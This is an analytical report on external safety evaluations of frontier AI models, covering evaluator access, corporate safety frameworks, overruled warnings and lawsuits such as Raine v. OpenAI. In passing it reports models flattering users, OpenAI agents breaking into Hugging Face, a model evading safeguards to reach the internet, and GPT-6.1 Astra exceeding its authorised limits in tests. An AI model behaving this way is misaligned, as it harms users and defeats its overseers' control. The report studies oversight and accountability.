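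Deeper access to a model makes dangers easier to find. An evaluator who can see the model's probabilities can estimate how likely a dangerous answer is without collecting thousands of answers. Retraining can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden, and some attacks on a model's inner workings have revealed behaviour that ordinary requests did not.

Evaluators also benefit from information about the model. If they know what data the developer trained it on, they can guess which dangerous skills it may have learned. If they see the developer's internal test results, they can compare them with their own. In one case, OpenAI only assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. That assurance has some value, since a false one would be a clear lie, but it does not let METR look for mistakes that OpenAI's testers missed.

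Evaluators often have little time. Apollo Research and the British institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, build software to bring out a model's abilities, or repeat tests that went wrong. A clean result after a week therefore mostly means that the evaluators' existing tests found nothing obvious.

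Developers have good reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. A model's probabilities can reveal details of its design, and a leaked list of ways around its safeguards would help criminals. Evaluators who work for several developers might also carry know-how from one to another. Longer tests take up staff time and can delay a launch. The model may also change so much during 20 business days that the evaluator is testing a different product by the end.

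Charnock and colleagues think that developers can probably manage these risks by borrowing methods from other industries. Developers could keep the weights on their own servers, let evaluators work on site, give them accounts that expire, and sign non-disclosure agreements with them. The paper relies on published research and discussions with experts, and does not measure how often evaluators leak secrets or how many more dangers they would find with deeper access.

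Non-disclosure agreements need particular care, since the one covering METR's early work gave it no right to disclose its own findings. A contract can protect a model's design and the details of an attack while leaving the evaluator free to publish its conclusions. Deeper access can also make evaluators, especially embedded ones, more dependent on the developer, because they have more to lose if the developer withdraws it.

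### Do evaluators help the companies more than the public?

Some critics think outside evaluation does more harm than good. They argue that an evaluation can prevent harm only if a law stops companies from releasing dangerous models, that no such law exists, and that evaluators attract money and talent that could go into campaigning for one. They also say they know of no case in which an outside evaluation forced a company to block, delay or restrict a model. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but cited its own safety standards, not an outside evaluator's verdict.

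Defenders reply that laws already exist, including the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and that evaluators helped to get them passed. They have not documented this influence, so it is hard to judge. They also say that legislators find it easier to require tests when tests and qualified testers already exist. American drug law developed in stages this way. Companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962, after a scandal had caused public outcry and earlier laws had made the requirement easier to introduce.

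The Gujarat experiment partly supports both sides. Plants reduced their pollution because a regulator could punish them, as the critics would expect. But Gujarat already had that regulator and strict pollution limits before the experiment, and the regulator paid little attention to the audits because it didn't trust them. A law that relies on outside evaluations therefore needs both evaluators who report honestly and someone with the power to act on their reports.

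The critics also argue that if evaluators look for dangers one model at a time, everyone comes to assume that a company may go ahead unless someone else shows that its model is dangerous. Because leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, the critics want companies to prove that their work is safe before they continue. They add that evaluators themselves admit they cannot show that a model is safe, and that telling the public what a model cannot yet do may encourage complacency.

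Defenders answer that evaluators did not create this burden of proof. In countries such as Britain and the United States, a new product is generally legal until legislators decide otherwise, so anyone who wants a ban has to make the case for it. An evaluation can also serve a stricter rule, such as Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, under which testing would continue but the company would have to make the case for safety. The critics' objection is therefore strongest against companies that treat a lack of proven danger as permission to launch.

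The dispute over independence is about both access and people. The critics say that companies decide who can test their models, when, and under what secrecy terms. They also report hearing from unnamed insiders who said they could not publicly oppose AI companies without losing access. Nobody has confirmed this, and METR's published criticism of Anthropic shows it is not true of every disagreement. But an evaluator who feels free to dispute a technical argument might still avoid calling for a launch to stop.

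The critics also point to staff who move between evaluators and developers, such as METR's head, who previously worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind. Defenders reply that expertise is scarce, and that financial regulators also hire from the industry they oversee. Some would rather judge evaluators by their decisions than by their former employers or friends. Others think shared social circles are a problem, and would welcome a competent evaluator with no ties to the developers.

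In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported much more honestly once the plants stopped choosing and paying them and someone checked their work. This suggests that changing the terms of evaluation could help even with the same evaluators, which matters when experts are scarce. The auditors were assigned at random, which would also have weakened many personal ties, so the result does not show that such ties are harmless. An independent body could still choose among a few qualified evaluators for each developer and exclude anyone who had recently worked there. The developer would also have to guarantee access for the whole assignment, or it could punish an evaluator by withholding the next model.

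## Tracing what happened to warnings and failed tests

An evaluator with good terms can report a real danger without affecting the decision to launch, because the finding has to pass through several people before it reaches someone who can stop the launch. In a hypothetical variation on the 14 May launch, a tester notes on 8 May that the model gave an amateur usable help with one task in ten, and she recommends a delay. Her manager's summary mentions "limited help on one task". The advisory group's note to the chief executive lists no blocking issues, and the system card reports a low risk. Nobody has lied, but the chief executive never learns that the tester recommended a delay.

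### How to follow a finding

To detect safety-washing, an investigator can follow one adverse result through the documents in order: the tester's notes, the report to the advisory group, the group's recommendation, the executive's decision, any briefing to the board, and the system card. For each document, the investigator can record the date, the exact wording, who received it and what that person had the power to do. If the writer of a document replaced a number with an adjective or left out a recommendation, the finding was weakened at that point, and the investigator can ask the writer why. Informal warnings are worth tracing in the same way, because an engineer's email may describe a problem that no test covers.

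Usually only courts, regulators and some embedded evaluators can see all of these documents. Other outsiders depend on testimony, leaks and companies' own accounts of their failures. These sources overrepresent warnings that proved right, because few people write about a warning that an executive ignored without consequences. They can show that a company overruled a warning, but not how often it does so.

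An adverse result can lose its force in at least four ways:

- The company skips the review, so nobody looks for the result.
- Executives see the result but give more weight to something else, such as good user ratings or a release date.
- The company changes its threshold, so the same result no longer requires any action.
- The reviewers recommend a delay, but they can only advise, and executives launch anyway.

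Executives who overrule a warning may still have decided well. NV's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) summarises an Axios investigation based on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with both companies' internal discussions. Some experts were convinced that humans could keep control of much stronger models, while others wanted to pause the training of new ones. An executive who rejects one researcher's advice may therefore be following another's. It is more revealing to ask whether the executive gave a reason at the time, and what finding would have changed the decision.

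### Skipped reviews: two episodes at OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for abandoning its charitable mission. The trial in spring 2026 covered two episodes involving OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed new models before release. Some accounts of the trial treat them as one.

Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, gave some users in India an early version of GPT-4 through its search engine, Bing, before the safety board had reviewed it. Microsoft denied this to the New York Times in 2024, then confirmed it after the newspaper published the claim. According to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider report, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked an expert witness about complaints that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 without first going through OpenAI's safety review.

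Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described the other episode in a recorded deposition. She testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reports that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, Murati answered "no". She had checked with Jason Kwon, the head of the legal department, and then had the model reviewed. The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

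In India, users received a model before its review, whereas on Murati's account the review of GPT-4 Turbo went ahead because she had checked a claim that would have cancelled it. The Business Insider report blurs this difference by describing Tasha McCauley, a former board member, as testifying that the false legal clearance concerned a launch of GPT-4 Turbo in India. According to Piedmont Exedra, Molo went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. Murati's account is better evidence on this point, since she says she arranged the review herself, but it doesn't show what the safety board found or whether the board could have delayed the launch.

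Murati now runs a competing company, which could give her a reason to damage Altman. But she also testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive when the board removed him in 2023, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She testified under oath, about a conversation she took part in.

Gold and Delouya report in *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that Altman largely responded to the accusations of dishonesty by asking Molo to direct him to specific testimony, or by saying he was unaware of the accusations. DW reports that when Molo asked whether he had misled people in business, Altman replied "I do not think so".

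*Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge dismissed the case. The jurors therefore did not have to decide whether Altman had made the claim about the legal department, or whether it was false.

The expert witness, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His argument is sound, although Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour and he took the facts from Molo's questions. Skipping the review of a harmless model does no immediate damage, but executives cannot know that the model is harmless until someone has reviewed it. A company that allows exemptions can protect itself by requiring the lawyer who grants one to put it in writing and send it directly to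 the reviewers. Under that rule, Murati would not have had to rely on Altman's word.

### Outweighed by good ratings: the April 2025 update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Its explanation of what went wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is one of the few accounts a developer has given of a warning it overruled.

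The engineers had combined several changes that each looked helpful alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened the part of the training that limited flattery.

Before the launch, the automated tests looked good. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically name flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no launch test that measured it. OpenAI launched on the strength of the favourable results despite the testers' vague unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

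Testers' vague unease can still be good evidence. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 updates flatter users too much, and testers feel uneasy about 60 of those 100 and 180 of the other 900. An update that makes them uneasy then has a 60 in 240, or 25%, chance of being too flattering, up from 10% for updates overall. These numbers are invented, but unease raises the chance to some extent whenever testers feel it about a larger share of bad updates than of good ones.

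User ratings may mislead executives about this fault, because people tend to like flattery. Suppose users prefer the new version for 90% of updates that flatter too much and 70% of those that do not. Among the 240 updates that made testers uneasy, users would prefer 54 of the flattering ones and 126 of the others. The chance of excessive flattery among the preferred updates is 54 in 180, or 30%, up from 25% before the ratings. The good ratings should therefore have made the company slightly more worried. Before letting a favourable result outweigh another, executives need to ask whether it would have looked different if the problem were real.

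OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, to give more weight to testers' impressions, and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch even when the numbers look good. If OpenAI later delayed a launch because of testers' impressions, that would be better evidence of change than the promise.

This was a poor decision but probably not safety-washing. OpenAI's account suggests that it misread the evidence, not that it would have launched the update regardless of what the testers found. But OpenAI wrote that account after users had publicly mocked the update, and outsiders cannot check how strongly the testers objected.

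### Outweighed by a release date: the staff emails

OpenAI executives also reportedly put a release date ahead of a warning about how the company was testing its models. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which reprints a September 2026 New York Times investigation, reports that two employees emailed top executives some months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July. The employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests needed to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company then added no new security measures.

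Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the newspaper that the company took any security reports or concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He said it recognised "a need to move faster" on security, had slowed some development, and was strengthening security in research and testing.

The reporters saw messages, so their story does not rest only on the memories of the anonymous employees. But they paraphrase the executives' replies and do not say which release the executives had in mind. The New York Times is also suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, as the article discloses. The timing does not prove that the monitoring the employees wanted would have prevented the break-in, though such monitoring might have alerted someone sooner.

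In the emails, the employees said that the company might not notice if a model misbehaved during a test. Unlike in the April 2025 case, they were not reporting that a model had failed. If they were right, the tests were less likely to produce an adverse result, and a later pass would be weaker evidence of safety. A system card would not normally mention such a complaint, because it reports test results and not staff objections to how the company obtained them.

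NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* carries a Reuters report from November in which five people familiar with the matter describe warnings to OpenAI's leaders and board that began before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. The warnings concerned outsiders stealing OpenAI's technology, not whether a model was fit to launch, so they provide little evidence of how the company treats test results. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and is among the most targeted organisations in the world.

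### Changed thresholds

A company can also leave a test result untouched and change its rule for acting on it. In the earlier example, launching was right only if the chance of danger was below 4.8%, because the harm from a dangerous launch was 20 times the benefit of a safe one. A model that passed the narrow test still had an 8.6% chance of being dangerous. If the company raised its limit to 10%, it could launch that model without running another test. But a 10% limit makes sense only if the harm is nine times the benefit, so by raising the limit the company would be claiming that the harm was less than half as bad as it had thought.

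In 2025, OpenAI replaced its "medium" limit with the rule that lets it release a model rated High if the safeguards are sufficient. The old rule also took safeguards into account, so the change is smaller than it sounds. OpenAI also removed persuasion, the category in which GPT-4o had received its highest rating, from the framework's tracked categories and left it to other company policies. A worrying result on persuasion can still influence OpenAI's executives, but the framework no longer sets a threshold for it.

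Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The policy now relies more on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models.

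Both companies therefore let competition affect how they respond to a bad result. OpenAI may relax its requirements only after a competitor has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's pledge depends on how far ahead it is, so in a close race it may not apply even if every competitor is behaving carefully. In either case, testers cannot know beforehand how the company will respond to a given result, because that depends partly on other companies.

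There are good reasons to revise thresholds. Developers wrote many of them before the abilities they cover existed, and a test that once separated safe models from dangerous ones may become so easy that every model passes. Attackers may find new methods, which would justify a stricter limit. A company that pauses alone may also let less careful competitors take the lead without making anyone safer. If executives no longer intend to keep a promise to pause, withdrawing it is more honest than leaving it in print and breaking it during a launch.

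The date of a change to a safety threshold is usually more informative than its direction. A company that revises a threshold before testing a model can defend the new limit on its merits, but if it makes the change after an adverse result and applies the new limit to the same model, it has probably chosen the limit to suit a decision it had already made. To rule this out, the company could publish each change with its date and reasons, state which unreleased models it had already tested, and judge those models by the old limit.

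### What the frameworks commit companies to

The most detailed comparison of these policies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score comes with supporting quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

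They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice that any of the 12 had on each criterion:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, including who decides | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
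| Overall | 18% | 54% |

At least one company had already committed in writing to each practice counted in the last column, which at least partly answers the objection that the standard is impossible. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can copy older industries without waiting for new science. Progress on risk limits is harder. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them.

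Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. They argue that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker commitment unless there is a log of changes and the reasons for them.

The scores rate companies' written policies rather than their conduct, so a careful company with a short policy could score below a careless one that promises a great deal. The scoring involved subjective judgment, and the criteria follow a 2025 proposal by Siméon Campos and others. Campos and at least two of his co-authors also worked on the comparison. Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, after the study appeared, so the 34% score may not apply to the current version. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and that vague wording can be a practical response to technical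 uncertainty. But if a policy says only that a company "may consider" a pause, the company can carry on after any adverse result without breaching the policy.

### Reviewers who can only advise

Even a fixed threshold needs someone to enforce it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend delaying a launch, but OpenAI's leaders may decide without the group. In most of the 12 frameworks, Stelling and colleagues could not tell who had the final decision or a veto. On having a senior executive dedicated to risk, Anthropic scored 75%, G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each, and the rest scored zero. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, whose job in other industries includes checking whether managers followed their own rules.

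A group without a veto can still influence a launch if executives find it hard to ignore. For example, they might have to answer its advice in writing and send both the advice and their reply to the board before the launch. The best evidence of a group's influence is how often it has advised against a launch and what the executives then did. If it has never advised against one, the models may all have been safe, or its members may have learned not to object. OpenAI's framework makes the second explanation harder to rule out because it commits the group to keeping its proposals as non-disruptive as possible.

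Reviewers and testers also need to feel safe reporting bad news. In October 2026, OpenAI fired safety researchers who had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. Three of them published a letter answering the allegations against them (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI defended the dismissals by alleging a breach of trust (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). The researchers said the dismissals would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns. That could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds, because colleagues who believe the researchers may keep their own doubts to themselves. Anyone tracing warnings afterwards would then find fewer of them and might wrongly conclude that staff had been satisfied.

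### Launches that companies stopped or restricted

Companies sometimes act on adverse results. The clearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. According to DT Next, the company said on 28 September that it would not release the model because of security concerns raised by its own researchers. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

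Commercial reasons could also explain the decision to hold back the launch. OpenAI had admitted a few days earlier that its latest model had got past new safeguards and reached the internet, and it had paused training of its most advanced models. Another escape, this time by a model on sale, could have been disastrous for business. Waiting also cost relatively little, because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and released GPT-6.2 in November. The case shows that a bad result can stop a launch at OpenAI when the company is under intense scrutiny. It is weaker evidence of what executives would do under less scrutiny, or with no other strong model to sell.

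In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, mainly so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. The company based this decision on its own findings about how well the model could discover and exploit such flaws. It wrote in the system card that its framework had not required the restriction. Executives deserve credit for going beyond their written rules, but those rules would also have allowed them not to restrict the model.

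The restriction cost Anthropic sales to the general public, but a limited release saves computing power, wins over large customers, and advertises the model as too powerful for ordinary sale. NV notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both restricted access to some models, citing the models' cybersecurity abilities, while continuing to develop stronger ones.

Other delays are harder to interpret. In July 2025, Altman postponed OpenAI's planned open-weight model, saying that the company needed time for more safety tests. The caution made sense because a company cannot take back a model that anyone can download. But he did not report a bad result, and a delay also gives engineers time to improve a product. OpenAI released the model that August. The voice feature of GPT-4o, which OpenAI held back in May 2024, is a better example of testing that led to repairs, because testers found specific faults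 and engineers fixed them before the wide release.

NV also reported that OpenAI planned to limit access to GPT-5.6 amid concerns at the White House. In this case the pressure seems to have come from outside the company, and the White House has powers over OpenAI that no evaluator has.

| Model | What the company did | Whose findings or concerns | Other reasons that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o voice, 2024 | Delayed it and repaired faults | OpenAI does not say who found each fault | Unfinished product |
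| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Delayed it for more tests | OpenAI's; no adverse result announced | Time to improve the model |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Released it to selected organisations | Anthropic's | Computing costs, publicity, large customers |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Planned to limit access | The White House's | Good relations with the government |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Cancelled the planned release | OpenAI's | Fear of another incident; other models to sell |

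The public record does not show that an external evaluator's verdict decided the outcome in any of these cases. Outside testers may have contributed, notably to the work on GPT-4o's voice, but the companies have not said that they would have launched without them.

A test can affect a launch decision even when executives have commercial motives. OpenAI would presumably have released GPT-6.1 Astra in October if the model had stayed within its limits, so the result mattered even if executives mainly feared for the company's reputation. Commercial motives may not be enough when a test reveals a risk to the public but not to the company. For example, a model that slightly raises the risk of fraud for millions of people may never embarrass its developer, and none of these five cases shows whether executives would give up a profitable launch to prevent that kind of harm.

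## How an evaluation protects a company in public and in court

An evaluation that could not have changed a launch can still be worth what the company spends on it. Customers, journalists and regulators may take it as a sign that the model is safe, and if the model later hurts someone, the company's lawyers can offer it as evidence that the company took care. In the hypothetical launch of 14 May, the chief executive could cite the biology tests if a senator or a judge asked what he had done to make the model safe.

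### What "tested by" leaves out

When a developer announces that a government institute tested its model, the claim is usually true. But many readers will infer that the institute also approved the release, because a government body that examines a medicine or an aircraft can forbid its sale. Britain's AI Security Institute has no such power. When the British government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, ministers wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that it was not a regulator, did not aim to designate any system "safe", and would not take responsibility for developers' release decisions.

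Evaluators tend to put such warnings in their own documents, which few customers read. A developer can use the words "tested by" after a pass, a failure or an inconclusive test. For example, Apollo Research declined to give an assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, but it would have been accurate to say that Apollo had tested the model. Inviting outside evaluators is weak evidence of good faith, since a developer with something to hide would be less willing to let them in. To learn more, a reader has to check the conclusions in the evaluator's own report.

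### Negligence: testing as evidence of care

Someone who sues a company for negligence in an American court has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury. Evaluations matter most to the dispute about reasonable care. A developer can show the court its test plans, results and outside reports, and argue that a careful company would have done the same testing. It can also point out that its competitors test in much the same way.

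The comparison with competitors helps but is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio, so the crews missed forecasts that would have sent them into port. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. An AI developer therefore cannot defend a week of tests only by showing that every competitor also takes a week.

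Hand later expressed the idea as a formula, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose two more weeks of testing would cost a developer $20 million in lost sales. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance the testing would lead engineers to find and fix a fault that would otherwise do $2 billion of damage. The testing would prevent $40 million of expected damage, so skipping it would be careless. But if executives would have ignored the finding, the testing would have prevented no damage, and an injured person would do better to argue that the launch itself was careless.

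Being careful does not protect a company from a strict product liability claim, in which the injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the injury. The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, make this kind of claim. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

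Product liability covers products but not services, and National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in court filings. If judges agree, the plaintiffs will have to rely more on negligence, where OpenAI's tests count as evidence of care. An earlier Florida case against another chatbot company, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, did not resolve the question. National Law Review describes the ruling as treating the chatbot as a product, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, describes the question as open. The parties settled before the court reached the merits.

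A safety test gives a company no immunity from either kind of claim, although California's SB 813, as first drafted, would have given some protection to developers certified by an outside body.

### Why boards buy expert opinions

Company law gives directors more direct protection when they rely on experts. Many large American companies, including OpenAI, are incorporated in Delaware. Under section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, employees or outside experts. For outside experts, the directors must reasonably believe that the expert is competent in the subject, and the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care.

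*Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) showed directors that they could be held liable for approving a deal without such a report. In 1980, the board of Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars, approved its sale for $55 a share after a meeting of about two hours. The directors had heard a 20-minute talk by the chairman, Jerome Van Gorkom, and had seen no valuation study. Although $55 was well above the market price, Delaware's Supreme Court found them grossly negligent. The directors argued that they had relied on Van Gorkom's talk, but the court said the law protects "good faith, not blind, reliance". The case settled for $23.5 million.

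The judges wrote that the law did not require a board to obtain a fairness opinion, a letter in which an investment bank states that the price of a deal is fair. But a letter cost far less than $23.5 million, so the ruling encouraged boards to buy one. The bank often earns much of its fee only if the deal goes through, so it has a reason to find the price fair.

Kisgen, Qian and Song (2009), in *Are fairness opinions fair?*, studied a sample of mergers in which 80% of the companies being bought and 37% of the buyers had obtained one of these letters. Among the companies being bought, the opinions made no detectable difference to the outcome. Buyers with an opinion paid a smaller premium over the market price, and an even smaller one if several advisers gave opinions. But their shares performed 2.3% worse when the deal was announced, and investors seemed most suspicious when the premium was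 large. Kisgen and colleagues concluded that buyers use the opinions partly to improve deals and partly as legal cover. They could not assign opinions at random, so some of the difference may arise because boards seek an opinion when they expect shareholders to question a deal.

The comparison suggests that an evaluation can be both a real check and a form of cover, and that it may have the least effect where nearly every company buys one. Section 141(e) would give less protection in an AI launch than in a merger. It covers directors and board committees, but at OpenAI the chief executive decides whether to launch. It mostly helps directors who are sued by shareholders, and it does not stop an injured user from suing the company. Directors who know that the testers had too little time, or left out the main danger, would struggle to show that they relied on the report in good faith.

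### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. In the *First Amended Complaint*, their lawyers at Edelson PC claim strict product liability, negligence, unfair competition and wrongful death. No court has yet tested the complaint's allegations at trial.

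The lawyers use the GPT-4o test week as evidence of carelessness. They allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, and that Altman moved the launch up to 13 May after learning that Google would present its new model the next day. They say this compressed months of planned evaluation into one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who asked for more time. They also quote the anonymous employee who told the Washington Post about the launch party.

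This evidence is weaker than it looks. An anonymous quotation in a newspaper is not normally admissible as proof, so the family's lawyers will need documents or a witness. The tests the Post said took one week were for catastrophic risks, such as hacking and biological weapons. Even six months of those tests would probably not have shown how the model treats a suicidal teenager. The family has to show that a careful company would have run a different test, and that the result would have led to a change that could have saved Adam.

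The law firm Edelson PC argues that OpenAI designed GPT-4o for long conversations but tested it almost entirely with single questions. Citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, the firm writes that GPT-4o scored 100% at handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-message tests, but 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation.

A drop from 100% to 73.5% would be serious, because a model with a 73.5% success rate would have a 79% chance of failing at least once in five independent conversations. But the longer tests may also have used harder questions, so the length of the conversation may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI had also updated GPT-4o since May 2024, and the version it tested for the GPT-5 card may not have been the one it launched or the one Adam used. The lawyers say only that the card "suggests" how OpenAI had tested GPT-4o before.

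The lawyers also object to changes in the written rules for ChatGPT's behaviour. In new rules published on 8 May 2024, five days before the launch, OpenAI told the model not to "change or quit the conversation" when a user discussed mental health. The lawyers say earlier guidance required it to refuse any discussion of suicide, but the guidance they reproduce covers only content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. In the new rules, OpenAI also told the model to encourage people to seek support and to give them crisis resources. Still, if OpenAI changed the rules during or after its last tests, the model it tested may have behaved differently from the product.

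OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. It answered that his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to it, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, which quotes NBC News. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) expresses sympathy for the family and says that the original complaint quoted selectively from the chats. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, along with what it called difficult facts about Adam's mental health and circumstances. The statement does not discuss how OpenAI tested GPT-4o.

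If OpenAI defends itself by arguing that GPT-4o passed mental-health tests, a judge or jury would need to know when the testers ran the tests, which version and rules they used, how long the conversations were, and what score would have delayed the launch. Passing a test of single questions would show that the company had considered the risk of suicide, but would not answer the complaint about long conversations.

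### Later suits and where the cases stand

Other plaintiffs have reused the story of the launch party. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* for Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian who survived a suicide attempt in March 2025, repeats the employee's quotation and the claim that Altman overruled his safety team. It also describes updates that OpenAI made to GPT-4o in November 2024 and January 2025. Those updates weaken the link between the test week and the injury, because Lines was using a later version than the one tested in May 2024. They also raise the question of how OpenAI tested them, which may prove more important.

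A judge in San Francisco now oversees many of these cases together. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists *Raine* among them, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts twelve. According to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, the cases were coordinated because they share questions of law and fact. In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). This procedural step does not bear on whether the claims are sound.

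Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. OpenAI also faces a federal case over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after conversations with ChatGPT. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April a federal judge let his estate's suit proceed alongside one his mother's estate had brought in state court. OpenAI may therefore have to defend the same tests before different judges, who could disagree about them.

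OpenAI could still win before any court examines its tests. Mondaq expects defendants to argue first that the claims are barred by free-speech protections and by Section 230, a law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. It expects courts to consider ordinary questions of design, warnings and cause only if those arguments fail.

### When the tests count against the company

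In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. A company that cites a passed test in its defence gives its opponents a reason to ask for the failed tests, the drafts and the emails about timing. A tester's memo showing that executives knew about a danger can hurt the defence more than having no test at all. If the company never tested for a danger, its opponents can ask why it didn't.

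Even a public admission can be used as evidence that a company knew about a flaw. On 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in a post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The law firm Edelson PC argues that OpenAI either discovered this in its rushed tests and launched anyway, or learned it later and kept selling the product. The firm also claims that OpenAI admitted the flaw only because the firm's suit had exposed its methods, but by the firm's own account, OpenAI published the post on the day the suit was filed.

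A company can also be liable for what it claims about its tests. These laws differ in who can use them and what they cover:

| Law | Who can act | What they would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| State consumer law | Mainly state attorneys general, sometimes consumers | The company misled consumers |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The company misled consumers about something that mattered to them, or treated them unfairly |
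| SB 53 | California's attorney general | The company made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about following its own framework |
| Securities law | Investors and the financial regulator | The company misled investors about something important |

Consumer law comes closest to covering safety-washing. A statement can deceive people through the overall impression it gives, even if every word is true. In the hypothetical launch, a regulator would have to show that the company's announcements encouraged people to think the model launched because it passed its safety evaluation, and that this mattered to customers.

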